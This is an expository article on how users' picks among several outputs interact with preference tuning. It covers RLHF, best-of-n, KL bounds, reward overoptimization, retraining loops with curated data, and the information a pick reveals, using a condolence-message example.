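# Human choice among AI outputs already tuned to win human approval

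## Two rounds of selection, one in training and one at the time of use

Many AI systems that write text or make images return several outputs for one request and let the user choose one. The developer has usually trained the underlying model, the generator, on earlier human judgments so that people approve of its outputs more often. This training is called preference tuning. Human approval therefore influences the result twice, during training and again when the user picks from the outputs on the screen, called the option set.

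A woman whose colleague has just lost his father asks an assistant for a short condolence message and sees four drafts. Draft A is warm and polished, draft B says much the same thing more formally, draft C is two plain sentences, and draft D offers to cover the colleague's work for a week. She picks one and sends it. This is the live choice, but most of what determined the content of the four drafts happened months earlier, in training.

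### How the generator came to write these drafts

The first stage is pretraining. A developer trains a neural network on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being updated) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then rambles through governors, senators and calendar facts. Given a request for a condolence message, such a model might well continue with more requests.

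Supervised fine-tuning teaches the network the format of an answer. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the network to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. After this stage, the network answers a request for a condolence message with a condolence message.

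Next, the InstructGPT contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts; the paper's diagram shows four outputs. This is almost the same as the condolence case, except that the contractor has no bereaved colleague to send the message to.

Contractors cannot rank every output a model will produce, so the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier project on summaries of Reddit posts, used a reward model whose number predicts the log odds that a labeler would judge the summary the better one. The reward model then scores the generator's outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) ran this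 stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, drops the separate reward model. It trains the generator to raise the probability of the preferred output, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Lambert works through the derivation and stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, implicit in the generator, and aims at the same optimum as the reinforcement-learning version.

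Current training recipes are more complicated. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of tuning that combine preference tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Much of the preference data that open projects now use comes from a strong model judging other models' outputs, without human involvement. The approval that shaped the four drafts may therefore have come from a model used in place of people. Even for the simpler 2022 recipe, Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

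### Two rules for how people choose

Turning rankings into a reward model takes some assumption about how choices relate to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule. Each output has a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers output $i$ to output $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

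The Luce rule extends this to several options. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, use it for people who pick one of four generated images. The chance of picking option $k$ out of $K$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose the four condolence drafts have scores of 1.0 (A), 0.5 (B), 0 (C) and 0 (D) for the person asking. If she sees only A and B, she picks A 62% of the time. If she sees all four, she picks A 42.7% of the time, B 25.9%, and C and D 15.7% each. A is still her most likely pick, but she chooses one of the lower-scoring drafts 57.3% of the time.

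How noisy her choices are depends on a number $\beta$ that divides every score. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more often she picks the top-scoring draft. With $\beta$ at 0.25, she picks A from the same drafts 85% of the time and B about 12%. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, the selector always takes the top-scoring option. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this family of rules for machine selectors.

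The Luce rule is a convenient approximation, but it should lose accuracy when drafts are most alike, because it keeps the odds between any two drafts fixed regardless of the other options. Replacing D with a near copy of A, also scored 1.0, lowers B's predicted share from 26% to 20%, even though people like B as much as before. In reality, the copy would probably take most of its share from A.

### Tuning as selection done in advance

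Selection without noise is called best-of-$n$, which means drawing $n$ outputs from a generator and keeping the one that scores highest. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common way to align a model at the time of use, since it doesn't change the model's parameters. It takes $n$ times as much compute to run. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

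When no outputs tie, best-of-n sampling multiplies each output's probability by $n Q^{n-1}$, where $Q$ is the share of the generator's outputs that score lower (*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, 2024). With $n = 4$, a draft with a median score becomes half as likely to appear, one at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as likely, and the very best four times as likely.

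Preference tuning does the same kind of thing. The objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a high reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (this $\beta$ is a different quantity from the noise scale above). Its exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

which is again the old probabilities, weighted upward for outputs with high rewards. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, showed that the match can be exact. Best-of-n is the solution of this very problem if the reward is, up to a small correction for ties, the logarithm of an output's rank among the generator's outputs and $\beta$ equals $1/(n-1)$. They then trained a generator to imitate its own best-of-n, so that a single draw would come out as if it had already won the contest. A cruder method, rejection sampling,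 has been part of many well-known training pipelines. Lambert describes implementations that draw 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, keep the reward model's favorites and fine-tune on those.

So preference tuning can fairly be called amortized selection, because the developer does the selecting once, in training, and it shapes every later output. Each of the four condolence drafts is, roughly, already the best of several candidates. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-$n$ applied to a best-of-$n$ generator equals best-of-$n^2$ from the original generator. By the same reasoning, if each draft is the best of 16 and the user takes the best of the four, the outcome is the best of 64. This holds only if she ranks drafts exactly as the training signal did, and there is no obvious reason she would.

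Live choices can also become the next round of training. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which people pick one of $K$ outputs and the developer trains the next generator only on the picks. With $K = 4$, one round can't raise any output's probability by a factor of four or more. In the limit of very many options, $t$ rounds of this loop are equivalent to preference tuning with $\beta = 1/t$. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the distribution of picks perfectly. No real generator can, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that assumption.

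To compare the amounts of selection in the two rounds, researchers mostly use the KL divergence, the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of an output, taken over outputs of the new model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the distributions before and after selection is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, researchers long used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) for a choice among four. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. The formula is exact if the generator never produces the same output twice, but overstates the change if drafts can coincide. The paper also proved that the selected output beats a fresh draw from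 the same generator at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for four drafts.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the strength of selection across methods, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Some of that KL comes from changes unrelated to the reward. A heavily tuned generator may therefore be many nats from its starting model without having undergone correspondingly strong selection.

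Some evidence suggests that the contest picture is more than an analogy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much true reward a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ (here measured in nats, not a number of options). They found that the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. They derived this from a toy problem of picking among independent draws from a bell curve using only noisy comparisons, and the same formula closely fitted their experiments with language models ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). On this law, a KL budget much above $\log M$ adds no further gain, because the comparisons do not hold enough information about which outputs are good. The same limit applies to training on picks.

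### Approval and true quality

A condolence message is good if it comforts the colleague who receives it. But the user judges it before the colleague has read it, and the contractor who rated similar messages in training had no particular colleague in mind. True quality is how well an output serves its real purpose, and approval from a person or a reward model is a proxy for it. Approval and quality can diverge early in the process. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in the preceding project gave good ratings to many summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. For their own project, they used detailed instructions, a shared chat room and constant checks to get labelers to agree with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

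Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues call it overoptimization when further selection on a proxy starts to hurt the true objective. To measure this cheaply, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its scores, and selected more and more strongly on the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Schweisthal and colleagues warned in 2026 that a larger $n$ in best-of-n can likewise amplify errors in the score.

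### What the second selection can add, and who makes it

How much room training leaves for choice is an open question. If all four drafts serve the colleague equally well, picking carefully gains nothing. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study, the guaranteed gain from each round of picking is proportional to the variance of the options' (exponentiated) reward, and repeated selection drives that variance to zero. Researchers have also found that tuning narrows the outputs of real generators in some respects, by varying amounts.

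A choice may also be a clue to what the person values. Choosing draft D, the only one that offers help, is a much stronger clue than choosing between A and B. If all four drafts were nearly identical, she may have just clicked on the first one.

The two selections may share the same mistakes. If contractors tended to reward a graceful phrase that bereaved people find hollow, the tuned generator will use it often, and the user may repeat their mistake by choosing it too. She might equally notice that the phrase is hollow, since she knew the man, unlike the contractors.

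Most of the experimental evidence on these questions comes from studies where a reward model, rather than a person, makes the second selection. This lets researchers test far more outputs than a person could read; Gao and colleagues pushed best-of-n to 60,000 per prompt. But a reward model gives the same answer each time, applies one standard to every user, and has no information beyond the prompt about the colleague receiving the condolence message. A person reads two or four drafts, chooses inconsistently, and can reject them all and write her own. The difference may be modest where tastes are widely shared; Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

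Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as their gold reward model, so it had learned from the contractors' rankings. Their "true" score is therefore the approval that a larger network predicts. This setup can show what happens when a small model copies a large one imperfectly, but it cannot detect the contractors' own mistakes, because the gold model would have learned to score those mistakes as correct.

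## Theory: how much a second selection can still gain

The calculation is easiest if we ignore true quality. Suppose the user ranks condolence drafts exactly as the training signal did, and that training perfectly reproduces best-of-$m$ selection, so each draft she sees is as good as the best of $m$ drafts from the untuned model. She reads $n$ of these drafts and picks the best.

### Best of m, then best of n

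Choose any level of approval, and let $q$ be the share of the untuned model's drafts that fall below it. The best of $m$ drafts falls below that level only if all $m$ do, which happens with probability $q^m$. The best of $n$ such winners falls below it only if all $n$ winners do:

$$(q^m)^n = q^{mn}$$

The best of $mn$ untuned drafts falls below the level with the same probability. This holds at every level, so the two procedures give the same distribution of approval. The rule that Sessa and colleagues state for rounds of equal size therefore holds for any $m$ and $n$.

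When $m = 16$ and $n = 4$, a single tuned draft misses the top tenth of the untuned model's outputs with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. The user's pick among four tuned drafts misses it with probability $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. Without tuning, the user's pick among four would miss it 66% of the time.

To say how much better the final draft is, one needs the shape of the distribution of approval scores. The usual assumption is a normal distribution. The highest of $k$ normal draws then lies, on average, this many standard deviations above the mean:

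$$e(k) = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{k-1}\, \phi(x)\, dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The formula is a special case of the one for draws of any rank in Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The integral has no exact general solution, so Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, recommends computing it numerically and storing the values. Its value is 1.029 for $k = 4$, 1.766 for 16, 2.344 for 64 and 2.827 for 256. After best-of-4 training, a pick among four drafts therefore gains $e(16) - e(4) = 1.766 - 1.029 = 0.74$ standard deviations.

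| Training | Average draft | After a pick among 4 | Gain from a pick among 4 | Gain from a pick among 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.029 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.029 | 1.766 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.766 | 2.344 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.344 | 2.827 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

All values are in standard deviations of the untuned model's approval scores. They can be checked on a calculator with Chen and Tyler's (1999) approximation, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/k})$. It is within about 0.02 of $e(k)$ for the values of $k$ from 4 to 256 used here, and within about 0.04 for $k = 2$.

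The live pick is just as selective in the last row as in the first. The chosen draft still beats a fresh draft from the same generator 80% of the time, and the pick still moves the distribution by 0.64 nats. But the drafts have become more alike in approval, with a standard deviation of about 0.70 for best-of-4 drafts and about 0.45 for best-of-64 drafts. Each gain divided by the matching standard deviation is a little over one. A pick among four therefore gains roughly one standard deviation of the variation left in the generator's drafts, so the size of the gain depends on how much variation training leaves.

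### When the gain does not shrink, and when it collapses

Reweighting outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$, the exact solution of the preference-tuning objective, is called exponential tilting, and it behaves differently from best-of-$m$. If the scores $r$ are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, completing the square gives

$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} \cdot e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

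After tuning, the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread as before and a mean higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. However hard the developer tunes, picking the best of four outputs still raises the expected score by 1.03 standard deviations.

At equal KL divergence from the untuned model, a live pick adds about twice as much to the average score of a tilted generator as to that of a best-of-64 generator. When both are 3.17 nats from the untuned model, the pick raises the best-of-64 average from 2.34 to 2.83 and the tilted average from 2.52 to 3.55.

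Sessa and colleagues showed that best-of-$m$ is itself a tilt, with the logarithm of an output's rank as the reward. Rank, the share of other drafts an output beats, cannot exceed 100%, and drafts crowd together near that ceiling. A normal score has no ceiling, and the tilted generator keeps its spread only because a normal distribution always has better drafts further out. Drafts more than 3.55 standard deviations above the mean make up about one in 5,000 of the untuned model's outputs. Approval of a four-sentence condolence message, however, probably does have a ceiling.

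When the approval score has an upper limit, the gain from a live pick shrinks quickly as tuning increases. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measures an output's approval as the share of the untuned model's outputs that it beats. For the untuned model, this score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model, so the best of $k$ draws averages $k/(k+1)$. A live pick among four raises the average percentile from 50 to 80 with no tuning, from 80 to 94 after best-of-4 training, and from 98.5 to 99.6 after best-of-64 training. These are the same picks as in the table, measured on a different scale.

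When scores have a ceiling, a strong tilt also leaves little for a second selection to gain. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before the tilt, the average draft afterwards scores about $\beta$ below the top, and the best of four about $\beta/4$ below. Picking the best of four therefore raises approval from 0.90 to 0.975 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only from 0.99 to 0.9975 when $\beta = 0.01$.

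When scores have a fatter upper tail than the normal distribution, the gain from a second selection grows after tuning instead of shrinking. If approval followed an exponential distribution, a pick among four would gain 1.08 standard deviations from an untuned model and 1.38 after best-of-64 training. So the 0.48 in the last row of the table depends as much on the normal distribution as on the two selections.

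The table also assumes that the training score matches the user's approval. Suppose instead that the two have a correlation of 0.5 across the untuned model's drafts, and that both are normally distributed. Best-of-64 training then raises her approval by only half of 2.34, or 1.17. It reduces only the variation in her approval that the training score tracks, so her approval still has a standard deviation of about 0.90. Her pick among four drafts gains roughly 0.92, nearly as much as it would have without tuning. A user who has unusual tastes, or who knows things about the colleague that no labeler knew, gains less from training and more from choosing.

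No real training run reproduces best-of-$m$ perfectly either. Sessa and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the developer measures the mismatch between the generator and its target. The "forward" KL divergence averages over the target's outputs, so training on it makes the generator cover everything the target might produce and can leave the outputs too spread out. The "backward" KL averages over the generator's own outputs, and training on it can make the variety collapse. In a test on news summaries with $m = 8$, the forward version earned less reward. An equal mixture of the two scored about as high as the backward version and matched the target better overall. So two developers who both aim at best-of-8 can leave their users with quite different amounts of variety to choose from.

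### Training a generator whose outputs someone will choose from

A developer who knows that a selection will follow can tune the model for it. Balashankar and colleagues asked which model wins most often against the untuned model when both go through best-of-$n$ before the comparison. They proved that this model still solves the ordinary preference-tuning problem, but with a transformed reward. For best-of-4, the transformations that are optimal or nearly optimal for a single output (the percentile $u$ itself, or its logarithm) were suboptimal, while $e^{10u}$ came close to the best possible.

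The logarithm mostly penalizes bad outputs. Moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward by only 0.11, while outputs near the bottom get an enormous penalty. With $e^{10u}$, moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 95 times as much as moving from the bottom to the median. This makes sense if someone will throw away three drafts out of four, because a bad draft then does little harm and an excellent one helps a lot.

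In experiments with one of Google's PaLM 2 models, this kind of training raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on Reddit summaries, compared with the strongest existing method. A larger model from the same family judged the results, so the gains are in a model's approval, not people's. The best transformation also depends on the number of options, and $e^{5u}$ did better when there were two.

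*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes a generator that works on its own from one that proposes candidates. The second kind learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and the mixture shifts toward variety as $n$ grows. Balashankar and colleagues have no variety term in their objective, so the variety comes from training for the best draft in the set. A developer who tunes for single answers and then shows four of them gets less approval than the same KL budget would allow.

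### A ceiling from divergence and a ceiling from data

Approval is only a proxy, and a limit on the gain in true quality would be more useful. Aouad and colleagues proved one. Their model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A request makes each response suitable with probability $p$. Someone has compared $M$ pairs, choosing the pairs without knowing the qualities or the request. Any rule that selects a response using those comparisons, and that moves at most $K$ nats from a starting rule blind to quality, has an average gain $\Delta$ of at most

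$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately.

For the divergence limit, if a rule picks responses without regard to quality, the quality of its pick is a normal draw. A standard inequality limits how much a shift of $K$ nats can raise the average, giving $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The exponential tilt reaches it exactly, since it raises the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ with a shift of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats.

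The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected quality is still average. At most about $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the request. Even a perfect choice can only pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

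The same reasoning covers a developer's training run and a user's pick, with different values.

| Symbol | In training | In a live pick among four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Spread of true quality among the untuned model's outputs | Spread of true quality among the drafts the tuned generator writes for her request |
| $K$ | Distance between the tuned and untuned models | At most 0.64 nats |
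| $M$ | Labelers' comparisons | Her own comparisons, six if she weighs every pair |
| $p$ | Share of compared outputs relevant to a given request | 1, since all four drafts answer her request |

For the live pick, $\log(1 + 2 \cdot 6)$ is 2.56, so the 0.64 nats are the tighter limit and she can gain at most $1.13\sigma$. A perfect judge choosing among four drafts of normally distributed quality gains $1.03\sigma$, which is close to that limit. She can hardly do better by thinking harder about four drafts, so she would have to ask for more.

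The amount of comparison data can limit the gain from training. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and one compared output in a thousand is relevant to a given request. Then $\log(1 + 600)$ is 6.4, and optimization can gain at most $3.58\sigma$. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit to $3.77\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the divergence budget near $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

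The user's pick, however, adds new comparisons between drafts that nobody has compared before. Once training has extracted everything in the labelers' comparisons, the remaining differences in true quality are ones the training signal doesn't capture. If the user can detect them, her pick raises quality by about one standard deviation of those differences, no matter how long the developer has trained the model. The gain is much smaller if she judges by the same surface features as the labelers did.

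The theorem caps the gain from the best possible use of the data, and a generator tuned hard on a flawed reward model can do far worse. Aouad and colleagues showed that, for large budgets, comparing every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the cap. Noisy Bradley-Terry choices don't change the cap, but they can lower the guaranteed gain. The formula fitted the experiments with machine judges, but Aouad and colleagues left a test with human preferences to future work. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because drafts for the same request resemble each other and a labeler's opinion of a phrase carries over to every draft that uses it. The parameter $p$ only roughly accounts for that carry-over.

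### Picking, retraining and picking again

In the retraining loop of Ferbach and colleagues, each round's picks become the next generator's training data. Write $n$ for the number of options, and call $e^{r}$ an option's weight, since the Luce rule picks options in proportion to it. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward that the first generator's outputs can reach. Their lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

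where $t$ counts the rounds. The average weight rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance that is left. Since the model assumes perfect copying of the picks, the rise is both what users gain by choosing in round $t$ and what training gains for round $t+1$.

The proof starts from the Luce rule. The expected weight of the pick exceeds the average weight of the options by the sum of the squared differences between every two options' weights, divided by $n$ times the total weight. On average, each squared difference is twice the variance. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the total weight is at most $n e^{r_*}$. Putting these together gives the lemma. (The printed proof has some inequality signs the wrong way round, but the argument works with the signs corrected.)

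Suppose a generator writes condolence drafts of four kinds equally often, with scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their weights, e raised to each score, are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.59 and a variance of 0.49. One round of picking among four drafts and retraining raises the mean weight by at least $\frac{3}{4} \times 0.49/2.72 = 0.14$. As the 1.0 drafts replace the others, the variance eventually falls, and so does the guaranteed gain. When only 1.0 drafts remain, the mean weight is 2.72 and picking can't raise it further.

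The model always ends this way. The average weight can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum. The variances therefore have a finite sum too, so they must approach zero. The generator stops changing only once all its outputs have the same reward.

Other kinds of variety can survive. If the first generator produces top-scoring outputs with some positive probability, the loop converges to that generator's distribution, restricted to those outputs. Because the loop removes only differences in approval, two messages that people like equally keep their original relative odds, however different they are. A user might then see four quite distinct drafts and gain nothing by choosing among them, at least by the average person's standard.

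With very many options, each round multiplies every probability by $e^{r}$, up to a constant, so $t$ rounds match preference tuning with $\beta = 1/t$. If approval is normally distributed, this tilting never reduces the spread, so the loop would keep improving forever. The lemma doesn't apply in that case because a normal distribution has no highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues assume a ceiling on reward, and argue that this is reasonable for images because pixel values have a limited range. Besides perfect copying, the proof requires unlimited picks, independent options and a single, fixed reward function.

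The collapse can happen without two of these assumptions, perfect copying and unlimited data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the researchers retrained an image generator for ten rounds, each time on 2,500 pictures selected from 50,000. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, the class proportions still drifted steadily apart, because the classifier was surer of some classes than others. So the approval that drives the collapse doesn't have to refer to the feature that ends up dominating.

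### When tastes drift toward what the model produces

A user would be most likely to question the assumption that taste stays constant. Someone who reads polished condolence messages every week may come to expect polish. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this effect to the loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Each output has a feature vector of length one, and users have a preference vector. The reward is the inner product of the two, which is high when they point the same way. Users choose by the Luce rule with sharpness $\tau$, and the developer retrains the generator on their choices. The preference vector then moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the average features of the new generator's outputs.

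With fixed tastes, the loop ends at whatever people liked most from the start. If tastes drift and the generator trains only on users' picks, the loop can end at any output, with the generator producing nothing else and users' preferences matching that output's features exactly. Wei and colleagues call the path to such a state "winner lock-in" and prove that an output with a strong enough early lead reaches it, while the share of all other outputs shrinks geometrically. This happens faster when users have more options to choose from at each pick.

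The theorem requires a very large lead. With four options, $\tau = 1$ and outputs whose features have nothing in common, the favourite must already make up about 89% of outputs, and the preference vector must lie within 0.25 of the favourite's features. The theorem therefore shows that a near-monopoly is stable. It doesn't prove that a slightly preferred style grows into one, although the authors describe the result that way.

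Their simulations start from a weaker lead. In one, about 10% of an image generator's pictures showed airplanes at first, and the simulated users cared only about airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the pictures showed airplanes. When users started out caring only about cats, the generator came to produce cats. But the preference vector moved only 1% of the way per round in these runs, so it could cover at most 18% of the distance over 20 rounds. Users also started out wanting exactly what they ended up with. A fixed taste would have led to much the same collapse, as in the airplane experiment of Ferbach and colleagues. The simulations confirm that early preferences decide the winner, but they are weak evidence about what preference drift adds.

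If drift does matter, it makes approval ratings harder to interpret. In a locked-in state, users rate every option highly and gain nothing by choosing, but the same would happen if training had found the best output. Ratings collected at that point can't distinguish the two cases, because users no longer have the taste that would have made them object.

### Mixing in reference data

Both groups study the same remedy, adding data from outside the loop to each round of training. This reference data might be human-made pictures or texts, or outputs saved from the first generator.

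For fixed tastes, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight ends above its starting level. They also prove that the generator stays close to the reference data if picks are a small enough share of the mixture, which with four options means below a quarter. With a share of one sixth, the generator never gets more than 0.92 nats from the reference distribution, and at least 69% of the original variance in weight survives, so later users can still choose between outputs of different weight. In a CIFAR-10 run with one third of the data from picks, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

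Wei and colleagues prove that when tastes drift, enough reference data makes the system reach the same end state from any starting point, so early accidents have no lasting influence. The proof relies on worst-case estimates, and at $\tau = 1$ it allows picks to supply no more than about 0.3% of the training data. At $\tau = 5$, the value used in the simulations, the limit is below one part in ten billion, so a developer who followed it would in effect ignore the picks.

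The simulations needed far less. When picks made up 10% of the data and the rest was an even mixture of the ten classes, the class proportions stayed nearly even for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. These results come from single runs, but repeat runs in an appendix follow similar paths.

The contents of the reference data matter as well as its amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) at 8% or more each while users started out preferring airplanes. When an even mixture made up half of the training data, the four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. Raising its share to 80% worked, at a simulated collection cost of 65,600 units. A mixture weighted toward the threatened classes kept all four above 8% with a third of the data and a cost of about 44,000. To design such a mixture, the developer has to decide in advance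 which kinds of output to protect. Users' picks can't guide that decision, because they would have eliminated those kinds.

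## Theory: what a pick reveals when the options are alike

A developer who treats picks as evidence about people needs to distinguish entropy, which measures how unpredictable a pick is, from information, which measures how much the pick reduces an observer's uncertainty about what the chooser wants. Suppose the woman writing to her bereaved colleague sees two identical drafts. She picks each with probability one half, so her pick has an entropy of one bit, the most a choice between two can have. But any other user would choose with the same probabilities, so her pick gives an observer no information about what she wants. With four identical drafts, the entropy rises to two bits and the information stays at zero.

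Let $u$ be what the person wants, $y$ the pick and $H$ the entropy. The information is then

$$I(u; y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_u[H(y \mid u)]$$

The information a pick gives about what a person wants is, on average, the observer's uncertainty about the pick minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew exactly what the person wanted. For identical drafts the two uncertainties are equal, so the pick reveals nothing. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses this difference to decide which question a learning system should ask next. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the observer knew what the person wanted.

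Robotics researchers ran into trouble by leaving out the second term. A popular method called volume removal picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses about the user. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a set of identical options gets the highest possible score under this method. The score is one minus the expected sum of squared choice probabilities. For $K$ options that sum is at least $1/K$, and identical options reach this minimum. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck before finding the highest-scoring question.

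### The information in one comparison

The Bradley-Terry rule gives the size of the effect. Describe each draft by a feature, such as how much religious language it contains, and let $w$ be the weight that she puts on it. If two drafts differ by $d$ on this feature and by nothing else, she picks the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wd}}$$

Let $y$ be 1 if she picks the first draft and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of her pick is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $w$ works out to $(y - p)\,d$. The variance of this slope is the Fisher information, which measures how tightly a pick pins down $w$. Since $y$ has variance $p(1-p)$,

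$$\mathcal{I}(w) = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

After many picks, the variance of the best estimate of $w$ is roughly one over the total Fisher information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the version for many features, which replaces $d^2$ with a matrix of products of the feature differences.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when she is equally likely to pick either draft. But as the drafts become alike, $d^2$ goes to zero, and so does the information. Once the difference is small, halving it cuts the information to about a quarter, while the entropy of the pick stays close to one bit.

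Very large differences are uninformative too, because the outcome is almost certain in advance. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Between these extremes, $p(1-p)d^2$ is largest when $wd$ is about 2.4, where she picks the draft she prefers 92% of the time. Even at this difference, an observer needs about 36 picks to estimate $w$ with a standard error of a quarter of its value.

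The formula applies to each feature separately. Drafts A and B differ in formality, so a thousand picks between them would show how much formality she likes. If neither draft mentions religion, an observer would learn nothing from those picks about her taste for religious language, however strong it is. But if two drafts differ only in religious language and she doesn't care about it, she will pick each half the time, and the observer can gradually learn that she is indifferent.

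Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs of outputs to send to human labelers, using two datasets and three language models. One rule chose the pairs with outcomes that were hardest to predict. Two rules built on Fisher information performed best and most consistently.

### Two kinds of user

Suppose half of all users want a religious condolence message, half want a secular one, and the two groups choose alike in every other respect. Learning which group a user belongs to then provides one bit of information. If the option set contains both kinds of draft and she always picks the kind she wants, her pick reveals the whole bit. If all four drafts are secular, both groups pick in the same way, so her pick reveals nothing about her group. The average information per pick, in bits, therefore equals the share of option sets that contain both kinds.

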